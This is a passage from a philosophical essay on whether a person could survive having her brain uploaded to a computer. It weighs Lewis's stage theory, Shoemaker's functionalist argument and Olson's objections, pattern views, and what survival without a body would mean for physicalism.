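In 1976, David Lewis proposed instead that a person is extended in time much as a road is extended in space. Anna's childhood is one part of her, and her Monday morning is a much shorter one, which Lewis called a *stage*. Two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork, and Lewis thought two people could share their earlier stages in the same way.

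If both machines run on Wednesday, then, there were two people in the scanner on Monday. They had shared every stage since birth, and so had the same body and thought the same thoughts. One went on to live in the first machine and the other in the second. This avoids the contradiction, because no single person is identical with both of the people on Wednesday. Both people who lay in the scanner survive, so Lewis can deny Parfit's claim that psychological continuity can hold without identity.

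It sounds wrong to say that two people were in the scanner. Lewis answered that when we count people at a particular time, we ordinarily count those who share a stage then as one. Similarly, a driver on the shared stretch before the fork is on one road in the everyday sense, although the map shows two.

Parfit objected that Lewis's account still has trouble with the desire to survive. Suppose the engineers switch off the first machine for good after an hour. One of the two people then lives only briefly after the scan, while the other may live a long time. On Monday they shared a single hope of surviving. If that hope was satisfied, it was because of the life in the second machine, which the short-lived person does not get. Lewis replied that people who share a stage cannot have separate hopes for themselves at that stage. They can at most hope that "we" survive, which is satisfied if at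 least one of them does, though someone about to enter the scanner might want more than that.

The theory also depends on the claim that people have stages, which many philosophers reject. It is still partly open to the charge of arbitrariness, too. It doesn't make anyone's survival depend on what happens in another room, but it does make the number of people in the scanner on Monday depend on what engineers do on Wednesday. Lewis could reply that this is no stranger than the number of roads on a stretch of tarmac depending on what happens further along. If he is right, the physicalist can still claim that psychological continuity of the right kind is enough for survival, without requiring Anna to be the only successor.

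### What philosophers think

Brain emulation is still far from producing a real case. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. But nobody has uploaded a fly, and *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that such maps leave out the exact strength of the connections between neurons. For human brains, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a five-year plan to train an AI model on scans of about 100 people. However, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that functional MRI, one of the methods involved, cannot pick out individual neurons.

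Philosophers have nevertheless given their opinions on uploading. In October and November 2020, Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, surveyed philosophers around the world who publish in English, or who teach in departments in six mainly English-speaking countries. They invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 of them (23 percent) completed the survey. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for those who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

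| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.65%, biological view 19.07%, further-fact view 14.86%, other 31.58% | 1,615 |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | Survival 35.24%, death 40.06%, other 25.52% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation) | Survival 27.46%, death 54.23%, other 18.80% | 1,016 |

The percentages can add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Biological views hold that we persist as living organisms do, and further-fact views, such as Swinburne's, hold that identity is something beyond both physical and psychological continuity.

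The psychological view was by far the most popular theory of identity, but fewer respondents thought that a person would survive uploading. Some of those who answered "death" may have doubted that a computer could be conscious, while others may have thought that it would be a new conscious person. More respondents said that a person would survive the teletransporter, which builds an ordinary human body and so raises no doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. The comparison is rough, because everyone received the teletransporter question, but the uploading question was compulsory for only a sixth of respondents and optional for the rest. Even with the teletransporter, fewer than half chose survival, as we would expect if many who favour a psychological view hold a narrow version of it, whereas a physicalist who wants Anna to survive the fire needs the broad version.

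## Whether the two theories fit together, and what would survive

The physicalist needs functionalism to put a mind in the computer and the broad version of the memory theory to make that mind Anna's. So far she has had to defend the two theories separately. Sydney Shoemaker argued for many years that functionalism already commits her to a psychological-continuity theory of personal identity. Olson thinks the argument fails but agrees that it matters. Most philosophers who accept the memory theory do so because it seems right in stories about people swapping bodies, and Shoemaker offered them an argument for it.

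### Shoemaker's argument

Suppose Anna is hungry on Monday morning. Low blood sugar typically causes this state, and it will probably make her eat if she believes there is food in front of her and has no more pressing aim. Her hunger combines with her own beliefs, not her neighbour's, and affects what she herself does. Shoemaker argued that this connection to the same person's beliefs and actions is part of what makes a state hunger.

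1. A mental state is, at least in part, a state that tends to produce certain effects in combination with its subject's other mental states.
2. Those effects are later states and actions of the same subject.
3. So if Anna's present states produce their characteristic effects in someone later on, that person is Anna.

On Shoemaker's view, whatever is hungry must be able to last until the hunger has its effects. This rules out a *mass of matter*, which exists only as long as the same particles stick together. Anna gains and loses atoms all the time, so a different mass fills her skin every fraction of a second. No mass can be hungry, because by the time the hunger leads to eating, that mass has gone and another one does the eating.

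Shoemaker also imagined a transplant of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that we use for thinking. As Hershenov (2006) describes the case in *Shoemaker's Problem of Too Many Thinkers*, a patient is working through a long calculation in his head, and a local anaesthetic keeps him from noticing the operation. He begins in one body, carries on while he is only a few pounds of tissue, finishes in another body, and can then recount every step. It seems that one person did the whole calculation, and if so, he went where his cerebrum went.

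Someone might object that this shows only what thinkers' lives are like in practice. Perhaps Anna can think because her thoughts always happen to have their effects in her, even though something else, such as the life of her body, keeps her in existence. Olson replies on Shoemaker's behalf that Anna would then have no thoughts now if surgeons were going to move her cerebrum next year, which is absurd.

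The argument shows at most that mental continuity is *enough* for survival. It leaves open whether Anna could also survive as a living body with no mental life. But the physicalist needs only the claim that mental continuity is enough. Suppose Anna decides on Monday to ring her sister on Wednesday, and on Wednesday the person in the computer makes the call because of that decision. If the argument works, and this is the right kind of causal link, the caller is Anna.

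### What else the argument would prove

Olson first argues that a cerebrum transplant moves an organ from one animal to another, as a liver transplant does, but does not move an animal. Mental continuity is therefore not enough for an animal to persist, and by Shoemaker's reasoning it would also follow that no animal can have mental states. This applies to dogs as well as people. Shoemaker accepted this, and suggested that we might need a new word for the thing that shares a canine animal's matter and thinks.

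This is awkward for a physicalist. On Monday, Anna and the animal in her chair consist of the same particles in the same arrangement, with the same surroundings, yet Anna thinks and the animal has no mental life. Physicalism might survive this if the physical facts taken together still determined which things think. But functionalists usually say that a thing's microstructure and surroundings determine what it thinks, and it would be surprising if functionalism itself implied that they don't.

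The argument against thinking animals also applies to computers. Computers routinely copy data to one another, so if a computer could think, another could take over its mental life without any hardware moving. Mental continuity is therefore not enough for a piece of hardware to persist, and on the psychological-continuity theory this means that no piece of hardware can think. The most the physicalist could say about Wednesday is that the machine houses a thinker, which could move to another machine.

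The same goes for souls. Locke and Kant both thought that one immaterial substance could be mentally continuous with another. If they were right, mental continuity is not enough for a soul to persist, and functionalism would then imply that no soul can think. A physicalist might welcome that conclusion, but this would be a strange way to refute Descartes, because functionalism is supposed to be neutral between physicalism and dualism.

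Olson thinks the argument must have gone wrong, because it proves so much from so little, and he locates the fault in the second step. Anna's hunger only ever makes Anna eat in the usual way, but that may just be because nobody transplants brains. It does not follow that her hunger *could not* make someone else eat. Functionalism is a theory of how mental states relate to one another and to inputs and outputs, not of how they relate to whoever has them.

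Shoemaker agreed that not every effect of Anna's hunger has to belong to Anna. If she lays the table because she is hungry, her sister may sit down and eat too. Only effects that come about in the appropriate way count. But functionalism leaves open which way is appropriate. If the appropriate way requires one living animal to be present throughout, then animals can think after all, and Anna died in the fire.

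The argument also leads to a contradiction if surgeons put the two halves of Anna's cerebrum into two different heads. Each person who wakes up can carry out the decision she made on Monday, so each should be Anna. The non-branching clause would remove the contradiction, but branching doesn't seem to be part of the nature of hunger or belief. And once Shoemaker allows that mental states can have their characteristic effects in someone else when a brain is divided, he needs to explain why they can't when it is moved whole.

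Olson's final objection applies the same reasoning to a physical property, mass.

1. Anna's mass combines with the forces acting on her to change her velocity, and only hers.
2. By Shoemaker's reasoning, if her mass later has its characteristic effects in something, that thing is Anna. Olson calls this relation *dynamic continuity*.
3. When Shoemaker's machine copies Anna's brain state into another head, her mental states have their effects in the person who receives them. Her mass has its effects in the body left behind.
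4. If both kinds of continuity were enough for survival, Anna would be identical with two different things, which is impossible.
5. So nothing with mental properties could have mass.

The same would be true of shape and temperature. Shoemaker offered the argument as a materialist, but it would imply that people have no weight or size.

### Who is sitting in Anna's chair?

Shoemaker was willing to deny that animals think, because this solves a serious problem for the memory theory. The human animal in Anna's chair on Monday morning has her brain, her education and her surroundings, so it appears to think. Anna thinks too. If the memory theory is true, she is not the animal, because she could go where her memories go and the animal could not. So there seem to be two thinkers in the chair, both having the same thoughts.

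It is hard to see how Anna could tell which of them she is. If she reasons that she is not the animal because she could survive the fire, the animal reasons the same way and reaches a false conclusion. Shoemaker called this the problem of too many minds. Hershenov prefers "too many thinkers", since two thinkers might share one mind, as conjoined twins might share a bruise.

The simple solution of *animalists* such as Olson is that Anna is the animal. On this view, there is only one thinker in the chair, and the memory theory is false. Scanning an animal's brain does not move the animal, so scanning Anna's brain cannot move her into the computer.

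A memory theorist can resist this in several ways. Noonan, for example, accepts that the animal thinks, but holds that the word "I" refers only to the person, even when the animal uses it. So when the animal thinks "I could survive the fire", it is thinking something true about Anna. This explains how Anna can know which one she is, but it still leaves two thinkers in the chair. Olson also objects that it makes being a person trivial, since the animal would be just as intelligent as Anna and would fail to count as a person only because it persists in a different way.

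Parfit later suggested that a person is only the part of a human being that does the thinking. There would then be only one thinker, but Olson argues that the suggestion is inconsistent with any psychological-continuity theory. If the thinking part were the brain or some piece of it, the suggestion would not help Anna, since her brain burned on Tuesday with the rest of her body.

Shoemaker's own solution was to deny that the animal thinks. Hershenov finds this unacceptable, partly because it fits badly with biology. Animals evolved eyes and immune systems because these helped the animals that had them. On Shoemaker's view, animals have brains but don't think with them, so no animal ever evolved an organ for its own thinking. Shoemaker could answer that a brain helps the animal anyway, because the thinker who shares its body keeps it fed and out of danger. That may explain why brains evolved,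 but his view still implies that no animal has ever felt fear, which would surprise biologists.

Hershenov also proposes another reading of the transplant. Perhaps one person began the calculation and a different person finished it, and neither of them knew. To make this more believable, he imagines that the surgeons separate the two halves of the cerebrum and each half continues the calculation in a new head. Both people would seem to remember starting it, but they can't both be the person who did, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. So someone can have a vivid sense of having done the whole calculation and be mistaken. Hershenov admits that he still finds it slightly more natural to say that the patient with the undivided cerebrum has switched bodies, which suggests that neither reading is clearly right.

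### Thick and thin properties

Shoemaker's *Functionalism and Personal Identity* (2004) is a reply on the link between the two theories, and his book *Physical Realization* (2007) sets out his wider view. According to Melnyk's *Comments on Sydney Shoemaker's Physical Realization*, the book relies on a distinction between *thick* properties, which only things that persist in a particular way can have, and *thin* properties, which things that persist in different ways can share.

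Shoemaker counted being in pain as thick and the firing of C-fibres as thin. On Monday, Anna and the animal both have firing C-fibres. Anna is also a person, and the firing and her being a person together realise pain. The animal is not a person, so it feels nothing. If mass is thin too, Anna can share the animal's mass without persisting as the animal does, which would answer Olson's last objection.

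It is hard to say why mental properties should be thick. Shoemaker had already drawn the distinction in 1999, and Olson replied that if people and animals can share thin physical properties, they can share thin mental ones too. Melnyk has a similar doubt. Perhaps a ship lasts only as long as its parts keep a ship-like arrangement, but something too small to be a ship could have its parts arranged in the same way. Similarly, psychology may determine how people persist even if things that persist in other ways have it too. Melnyk also wonders why Shoemaker objects to two things being in pain when he accepts that two things press down on the bathroom scales. The distinction may allow Anna to have a weight, but the second step of the argument still lacks support.

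Shoemaker's position continued to change. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* classes the view he expressed in 2010 as a weak form of animalism. According to this form, people are animals in a sense that leaves open whether psychology affects how they persist.

Some positions fall between Shoemaker's and Olson's. Lawrence Davis endorsed Shoemaker's argument with qualifications in 1998. *Functionalism, the Brain, and Personal Identity* (Davis 2001) argues that functionalism does not clearly imply that a person survives even a transplant of the whole brain. It definitely does not imply survival when surgeons move only the cerebrum, or in some cases where they gradually replace the brain with something inorganic. On this view, functionalism avoids some of Olson's objections because it implies less about survival, but it is also less useful to the physicalist.

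Olson allows that functionalism may have implications for identity. People with amnesia or under hypnosis do not behave quite as the theory predicts, so functionalists can claim only that mental states *roughly* fill their roles. If we then looked for things whose states roughly fill those roles, we would find animals. Animals could then think, but the memory theory would not follow.

Even if Shoemaker's argument works for transplants, it may not work for Anna, because in a transplant the same tissue goes on thinking, whereas the fire leaves only a recording. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, notes that by 1997 Shoemaker found it plausible that a person could survive a brain-state transfer, but conceded that he could not reconcile this with the idea that a mind is an individual substance. Hershenov says that Shoemaker gave the belief up. The physicalist therefore has to defend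 the broad memory theory without much help from functionalism, and she has to explain what gets from Anna's skull to the machine.

### Moving a person without moving matter

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1997 that a materialist cannot accept this kind of transfer as survival. Olson argues for the same conclusion in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*.

1. Anna is a material thing, made entirely of matter.
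2. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, but it cannot replace all of it at once.
3. None of the matter that made up Anna is in the computer.
4. So Anna is not in the computer.

Olson thinks the underlying problem with uploading is that transferring information about a thing doesn't move the thing itself, and that the familiar puzzles about duplicates are only symptoms of this problem. Nobody could send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. If transferring information were enough to move Anna, someone could write the information in a letter and send her by post.

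The second premise is close to Swinburne's quasi-Aristotelian assumption. Swinburne adds that Anna could survive the loss of her whole body and concludes that she has a soul, while Olson starts from the claim that she is entirely material and concludes that she could not survive that loss. A physicalist who thinks that Anna is both material and alive on Wednesday has to reject the assumption they share.

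It is not easy to reject. Olson bases it on the idea that a material thing has to cause its own continued existence. It may need outside help, such as food and oxygen, but that help can't be the whole cause. In Anna's case, the engineers and their machines seem to be the whole cause. A broad theorist can reply that Anna's brain did contribute, because its state on Monday determined what the scanner recorded and so what the computer does on Wednesday. But Anna's appearance also determines what a photograph of her shows, and the photograph is not a later phase of her life.

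Merricks (1999) argues in *Endurance, Psychological Continuity, and the Importance of Personal Identity* that if people *endure*, their persistence through time cannot simply be psychological continuity. If Anna endures, the whole of her is present at each moment of her life. For her to last from Monday to Wednesday is then just for the whole person present on Monday to be identical with the whole person present on Wednesday. But even a rock is identical with itself, and a rock has no psychological continuity with anything.

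The physicalist could make the weaker claim that continuity guarantees identity but isn't the same thing as identity. But then she can't explain Anna's move to the computer as nothing more than having the right psychological links. The physicalist also has to say what sort of thing Anna is that could make such a move.

### Statues and stages

According to the *constitution view*, Anna is a material thing but not an animal. An animal constitutes her, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. If a sculptor replaces the statue's arm, a slightly different lump constitutes the same statue. Shoemaker and Lynne Rudder Baker held that we are related to animals in this way. Perhaps an animal constitutes Anna until Tuesday and part of a computer constitutes her from Wednesday.

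Olson objects that this only repeats the claim that Anna can exchange all her matter at once. The statue's new arm joins an old torso, but no part of Monday's Anna is there for the new parts to join. Goldwater adds that a thing made of parts can change them but can't shed them all the way a snake sheds its skin. The constitution theorist can answer that people are special, and that our judgements about cases like Anna's are the evidence for this. This position is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think Anna survives.

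Anyone who holds this view must also deny that the computer thinks. Before Wednesday the machine was an ordinary object with no mind. If running the program made it think, the problem of too many thinkers would return, because the machine room would contain both Anna and a thinking computer, each apparently remembering Anna's childhood. Olson concludes that anyone who believes in uploading must say that people can live in computers but that no computer could be a person.

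Lewis's theory that people are made up of stages gives a better answer to the question of what moves. Nothing has to move, because one part of Anna is in the scanner on Monday and another is in the computer on Wednesday, just as one part of a road is in France and another is in Spain. The theory also lets psychological continuity play the role that Merricks says it cannot play for enduring people, because it links different stages rather than linking a person to herself. And it eases the problem of Anna and the animal both thinking in her chair. They share their stages on Monday, so only one stage is thinking at any moment.

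Many stage theorists also believe that any things, however unrelated, make up a further thing. Olson's example is an object composed of the singer Barry Manilow's nose, Plato's fourth year and Yugoslavia. If such objects exist, so does one composed of Anna until Tuesday and the computer from Wednesday. But such an object would have existed even if nobody had scanned her. Goldwater points out that, on this theory, Napoleon and the International Space Station also compose something, yet Napoleon did not become a space station.

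It is therefore easy for some material thing to get into the computer, but hard to show that this thing is a person. The stage theorist says that stages belong to one person when psychological continuity of the right kind links them. Olson doubts that a scan provides the right kind. He imagines that kidnappers scan his brain without harming him, create a person in a computer, and let him choose whether they torture him or that person. Even if he were completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the person in the computer. He thinks that if uploading preserved what matters in survival, he should not care which they chose.

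The case differs from Anna's because Olson's body is still there. Perhaps being uploaded is as good as surviving only when nobody is left behind. Olson knows of no philosopher who has held this, since it would make what matters to a person depend on who else exists. A stage theorist could instead say that Olson's preference is a habit, natural for people who have never lived among copies of themselves. Olson accepts that he may be wrong about this. If physicalists are willing to believe in stages, the stage theory remains their best way to hold that an entirely material Anna is in the computer.

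### Types and patterns

On the remaining answers, Anna is more like a text. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, we can count twenty words, or one word printed twenty times. Philosophers call the twenty printed words *tokens* and the single word a *type*. Walker applies this distinction to people. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is long gone, but the play survives in its copies. Similarly, the token Anna died in the fire, but the type Anna has a new token in the computer. If the engineers run two machines, the type has two tokens, without contradiction.

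Walker argues that the type is much of what we care about. In his thought experiment, advanced aliens tell you that within twelve hours you will have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and impair your intelligence. They can make a perfect copy of you with healthy arteries, but only one of you may live. Most people Walker has asked would rather the copy survived. He stipulates that the choice is selfish, so a wish to spare the family can't explain their answer.

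This may show that a copy can be worth more to us than a damaged original, but it does not show that Anna herself is in the computer. Descartes's argument is about the particular thing that was thinking on Monday morning, and Walker agrees that this thing burned. Thoughts and headaches also seem to belong to tokens, since it is hard to say that the type has a headache if there are two tokens on Wednesday and only one of them has it.

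Some enthusiasts for uploading go further and say that a person simply is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if something like this is true. As a child, he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a piece of paper down a telephone line. The machine actually sends instructions for marking another piece of paper. In the same way, a scanner can send Anna to a computer only if she is the information stored in her brain and not the thing that stores it. Scanning can preserve a novel but not a painting, because one copy of a novel is as good as another.

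Goldwater uses this to criticise Chalmers, who defends uploading but seems to treat minds as particular things. Chalmers argues that Anna would survive if surgeons replaced her brain bit by bit, and that doing it faster, even instantly, should make no difference. Goldwater replies that gradual replacement is not a slow kind of uploading. Someone who replaced a sheet of paper one fibre at a time would not be faxing it, however fast they worked. This shows that even an instant replacement inside Anna's skull would differ from starting a program in another building, though it does not show that speed matters.

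Goldwater does not say whether people are abstract. Olson is sure they are not, because patterns, like numbers, do not change, whereas Anna changes when she falls asleep and wakes up. If someone removes a chair from a room of seventeen, the number of chairs in the room changes, but the number seventeen does not. Anna's body also has many patterns, including the arrangement of her limbs and the flow of food through her gut, and Olson cannot see what would make only one of them conscious.

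Goldwater offers some replies on behalf of the pattern view. An author can revise a novel, and not only a copy of it, so perhaps some abstract objects do change. Saying which pattern is Anna is no harder than saying exactly which atoms belong to a material object. And a dualist can say "I run fast" although, strictly, only his body runs. But if Anna thinks only in the way the dualist runs, something else is doing her thinking. It is then natural to suppose that this other thing is Anna, which brings back the problem of the two thinkers in the chair.

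### Is uploading dualism in disguise?

Several critics think that believers in uploading have become dualists without noticing. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, writes that the idea of replacing one's brain and body presupposes "a particular kind of Cartesian substance dualism". Defenders of the idea treat the brain as hardware and the mind as software, which he sees as a new version of the ghost in the machine. Searle had already argued in 1980 that believing programs can think involves a kind of dualism.

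The accusation depends on confusing independence from a particular body with independence from all bodies. A program that can run on a different machine still needs some machine to run. On Tuesday night, when there is only a recording, Anna doesn't think at all. Descartes held that he could go on thinking even if there were no bodies of any kind. Nothing in Anna's case suggests this, and on the constitution and stage views she is a material thing both before and after the fire.

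The charge has more force against the pattern view. If Anna is a pattern, she is not made of matter, even on Monday, and Olson counts any such view as one on which we are immaterial. She would still be very unlike a soul, since a pattern does nothing by itself. But someone who holds this view cannot also say that Anna is physical in the way her brain is.

Hauskeller has a further argument that does not depend on the label. Two people could read the same novel at the same pace, so absorbed that for a while their thoughts are exactly alike, and they would still be two people. He concludes that a mind always belongs to a particular self, and that copying the mind's contents does not copy the self. This is a good objection to the claim that matching contents are enough, but the memory theorist does not claim that. She also requires the later states to depend on the earlier ones, and neither reader's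 thoughts come from the other's. Hauskeller is not a dualist about the self either. He says that he exists while he is unconscious, breathing and with his blood circulating, which puts him close to the animalists.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, finds a different source for dualism's appeal. People who think uploading is *possible* usually believe that survival consists in continuities of various kinds, like the survival of a nation. People who *want* it usually care whether the person in the computer will really be them, in a deep, all-or-nothing sense that seems to require an indivisible soul. Weir argues that these two attitudes are incompatible. This is a problem for anyone hoping to live forever in a computer. But the physicalist answering Descartes claims only that Anna could survive, not that Anna has any reason to look forward to it.

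## What follows for physicalism if survival without the body is possible

Suppose the physicalist can meet the objections to uploading, so that Anna could survive the fire and be the person in the computer on Wednesday. If Anna could exist without her body, then by the necessity of identity she and her body are two things, even on Monday, when she lies in the scanner and they take up exactly the same space. A physicalist who thinks that a person is a living human body has to give up that view. Contrary to what Descartes would say, she can remain a physicalist, because two things can be distinct without either of them being immaterial.

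### The statue and the clay

A statue is not the lump of clay it is made from, because the lump exists before the statue and can outlast it. Yet the statue contains nothing but clay and weighs the same as the lump.

A statue and its lump of clay would differ even if their histories matched. Suppose a sculptor created both at the same moment, by pressing two half-figures together, and a bomb later destroyed both at once. Even then, only the lump could have survived being squashed. Kripke noticed this, and allowed that non-identity may be a weak conclusion. Yablo thinks Kripke understates how weak it is. A proof that we are not identical with our bodies leaves us as closely tied to them as statues are to their clay, so it is not the severe blow to materialism that people had expected.

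The comparison shows only that if Anna could survive the fire, she might still be made entirely of matter. It does not show that she could survive it, since statues never exchange all their clay at once, and van Inwagen denies that any material thing could.

### What Anna is like and what she could survive

Yablo explains the point by distinguishing categorical from hypothetical properties. A thing's *categorical* properties, such as its shape or its being in pain, concern only what it is actually like. Its *hypothetical* properties, such as fragility, depend on how it would, could or must have been in other circumstances. The statue and the lump are almost exactly alike in their categorical properties, but only the lump has the hypothetical property of being able to survive a squashing.

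"Anna could exist without her body" describes a hypothetical property. A dualist like Descartes also believes in a large categorical difference, because he thinks that Anna takes up no space and that her body does not think. He needs to state this carefully, since even a soul outside space would have the physical property of coexisting with a body of a certain weight. He should say that Anna is purely mental *in herself*, leaving aside her relations to other things. Yablo arranges the claims a dualist might make from weaker to stronger. Shortened and applied to Anna, they are:

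1. Anna is not identical with her body.
2. Anna could have existed without her body.
3. Anna could have existed without any material things.
4. Anna could have existed with nothing but her thoughts and experiences.
5. As things are, Anna is in herself purely mental, and her body is in itself purely physical.

Survival in the computer supports the first two claims, and survival in ectoplasm would support the third. The fourth describes a mind that nothing realises, which functionalism rules out. Only the fifth is about what Anna is actually like, and none of the others entails it. Yablo accepts the fourth claim about himself until someone finds a specific reason to doubt it, but he sees no reason to believe the fifth.

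Descartes believed the fifth, but it is hard to find his argument for it. He said that mind and body are "really distinct", a technical term which, as Burgess explains in *A Logician's Perspective on the Relation Between the Mind and Body* (2024), meant that one could exist without the other. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes argued that however closely God joined a mind to a body, God could still separate them, so they would remain really distinct. But the lump is also really distinct from the statue in this sense, and that makes no difference to what either is like while the statue lasts.

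Many interpreters fill the gap with an extra premise:

1. Anna could exist without being embodied.
2. Whatever is embodied is necessarily embodied.
3. So Anna is not embodied now, and is at most closely joined to a body.

Yablo thinks the second line seems plausible only because we confuse being a body with being embodied. Anything that is a body is essentially one. But a thing is embodied, in his sense, if it is almost exactly like some body in its categorical properties, and it might be so at one time and not at another. Someone who assumes that only bodies can be embodied has assumed that the physicalist is wrong about Anna.

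Descartes had one other argument for the fifth claim. In 1647 his former disciple Regius suggested that thought and extension (taking up space) might be two attributes of a single thing, since they are different but not opposed. Descartes replied that a single thing would then have two natures, which he considered contradictory unless the thing was a composite, as a man is of soul and body. If "composite" only means having two attributes that we can understand separately, Regius would agree that the thing is composite. If it means having separate parts, Descartes needed to show that only a thing with a thinking part and an extended part could both think and take up space, and Yablo can find no argument for this. Locke later wrote that it is not much harder to conceive of God adding thought to matter than of God adding a second substance that thinks.

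The physicalist can therefore say that on Monday Anna thought and had the same weight and shape as her body. If she and her body were alike in every way, her body was thinking too, and the physicalist needs one of the answers we have already considered to the problem of too many thinkers. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't introduce a soul, because the second thinker is made of flesh and blood.

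### Surviving without a surviving part

Swinburne's argument does not have the same gap, because his premise 3 is that a conscious person could not survive the loss of her whole body unless she already had a soul. If the broad memory theory is true, Anna's case is a counterexample to this premise. She has no soul on Monday and loses her whole body on Tuesday, yet she exists on Wednesday, because the memories and character present then depend in the right way on those of Monday. That relation can hold even though no part of Anna on Monday is still part of her on Wednesday. So her survival is no reason to think that a hidden part of her escaped the fire.

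Rejecting premise 3 also makes premise 2 easier to accept. Alston and Smythe argued against premise 2 by supposing that the person is purely material, and their argument relied on premise 3. If premise 3 is false, a purely material Anna can outlast her body, so a physicalist who holds the memory theory can accept premise 2, or something close to it. Premise 2 implies that Anna could survive even if nobody had scanned her, so this physicalist must allow that the last states of a brain might act directly on something elsewhere. Van Inwagen and others who think that no material thing can replace all its matter at once can instead accept premise 3 and reject premise 2. Swinburne needs both premises, but the physicalist's usual reason for accepting either one is a reason for rejecting the other.

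He answers that the memory theory treats people differently from desks and trees, which last only if some of their stuff does. He admits that anyone who grants premise 2 can either make people an exception to this rule or keep the rule and allow for stuff that is not matter. He chose the second, and describes it as in a way a concession to the materialist, because it preserves most of Aristotle's view that the identity of any substance depends on its stuff and its form.

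A single theory for people and desks would be an advantage, but this one is less unified than it sounds, because it applies one rule to everything only by introducing a kind of stuff that no desk contains. The memory theorist has two rules but only one kind of stuff. She can also point out that the rule fails for other things. If someone treads on a plastic chess set, the players can finish their game on a wooden one, and nobody thinks that an immaterial chess set carried the game across. Swinburne would presumably reply that a game is something people do, whereas Anna is a thing. That is fair, and it shows again that the memory theorist has to explain what sort of thing Anna is.

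His complaint about duplicates is more serious. He objects that rival theories either allow two later people to be Anna or make her identity depend on somebody else. But this doesn't favour souls, because he says himself that a theory requiring most of the same brain matter would avoid both faults. He passes over that theory because he thinks premise 2 has shown that people can survive without any of their matter. A physicalist who is worried about duplicates can therefore adopt the brain-matter theory and reject premise 2.

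Swinburne also offers a defence of premise 3 that does not use the rule about stuff. Perhaps each person has an *individual essence*, a property such as being that very person, which nobody else could have in any possible world. If Anna survives because her individual essence does, and the essence can exist on its own, then it is substantial enough to count as a soul. He finds this idea in Duns Scotus and, less explicitly, in Aquinas, and grants that individual essences are "very strange properties indeed". A physicalist can agree that Anna has the property of being Anna. But the statue also has the property of being that statue, and this property cannot remain once the statue is gone. We would need some reason to think that Anna's essence is different, and that reason cannot be premise 3, because premise 3 is the claim being defended.

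### From some mind to Anna's mind

The computer is at least a physical object. If Anna could also survive in ectoplasm, the physicalist has to grant that Anna could exist when no part of her was physical. It is easy to run together two claims here:

- There could have been a mind that was not physical.
- Anna, who is physical, could become a mind that is not physical.

Functionalism supports the claim that a mind could be made of ectoplasm, but not the claim that Anna could survive without her body. A world that contains an ectoplasmic mind may be one where Anna never existed, or where she died in the ordinary way. Similarly, the fact that money can be metal or paper doesn't mean that a coin can turn into a banknote.

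The broad memory theory provides the link, but the standard narrow view does not. In a world with different laws of nature, the last states of Anna's burning brain could reliably produce matching states in a cloud of ectoplasm. If nobody else is psychologically continuous with Anna, the broad theory implies that the mind in the ectoplasm is hers.

Even the broad theory implies only that Anna could *become* ectoplasm, not that she could have been ectoplasm from the start. This is because the theory connects earlier and later parts of one life, and a being who was always ectoplasm would have no physical past to connect with. Many philosophers, following Kripke, think that someone who grew from a particular fertilised egg could not have begun in any other way. Yablo avoids conflict with this view by claiming only that he could have existed in a purely mental condition for a considerable part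 of his life. The physicalist can similarly say that Anna might have had a physical childhood and been ectoplasm in old age.

Shoemaker worked out this kind of reply in the 1970s. Yablo credits three of Shoemaker's papers, including "Embodiment and Behavior" (1976) and "Immortality and Dualism" (1977), with developing the idea that a person might exist without anything material, as long as something else gave rise to her mental life as her body does now. Shoemaker was nevertheless a physicalist. Melnyk quotes his later definition of physicalism as the view that all states and properties of things are "physical or physically realized". Anna's headache on Monday meets this condition because her brain realises it, even if a headache in another possible world has a different realiser. Shoemaker therefore gives the physicalist two answers to Descartes. Imagining ourselves without bodies does not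 show that we could exist without them, and even if we could survive in ectoplasm, we might still be wholly physical now.

Boyd's (1980) *Materialism without reductionism: What physicalism does not entail* is more about mental states than about the people who have them. Jerry Fodor had held that each particular mental state or event is identical with some physical one. According to the encyclopedia article *Nonreductive Physicalism*, Boyd held instead that physical entities wholly constitute each one. He called the types of state that psychology describes "configurational", which Joseph Levine, in *Materialism and Qualia*, treats as another name for functional states. Pereboom and Kornblith (1991) say that this non-reductive materialism quickly became the standard position.

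Anna's decision to ring her sister illustrates the difference between identity and constitution. If the decision is identical with a certain event in her brain, that very decision could not have taken place in ectoplasm, although another decision just like it could. If the brain event constitutes the decision, as clay constitutes a statue, the same decision might have been constituted by something else, perhaps something non-physical. Boyd's view therefore allows the physicalist to concede even more, namely that Anna's particular thoughts might have been non-physical, while holding that they are in fact entirely physical.

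### Physicalism as a claim about the actual world

On this approach, whether physicalism is true depends on what actually fills the mental roles. Being able to describe the roles in physical terms is not enough. *Pereboom's Robust Non-reductive Physicalism* gives the example of an immaterial angel doing the work of a neuron in someone's brain. We can describe the neuron's job in biological terms, but if an angel were doing it, physicalism would be false.

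Most philosophers therefore think that physicalism is contingent. Lewis called it "a merit of our world that not all other worlds share" (quoted by Francescotti in *The problem of extras and the contingency of physicalism*). Turning this thought into a definition is harder than one might expect. The natural starting point is supervenience, which makes physicalism true of our world if every possible world that duplicates ours physically, including its physical laws, duplicates it in every other way too.

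Physicalism can be true without being necessary, even though this definition mentions every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* explains why. Let S be a complete physical description of our world, and S* a complete description of everything in it. If physicalism is true, S entails S*, and if one statement entails another, it does so necessarily. But it is a contingent fact that S* describes everything in our world, since there might have been more. In the same way, it may be true that my aunt's favourite statement entails my uncle's, but this would have been false if they had had different favourites.

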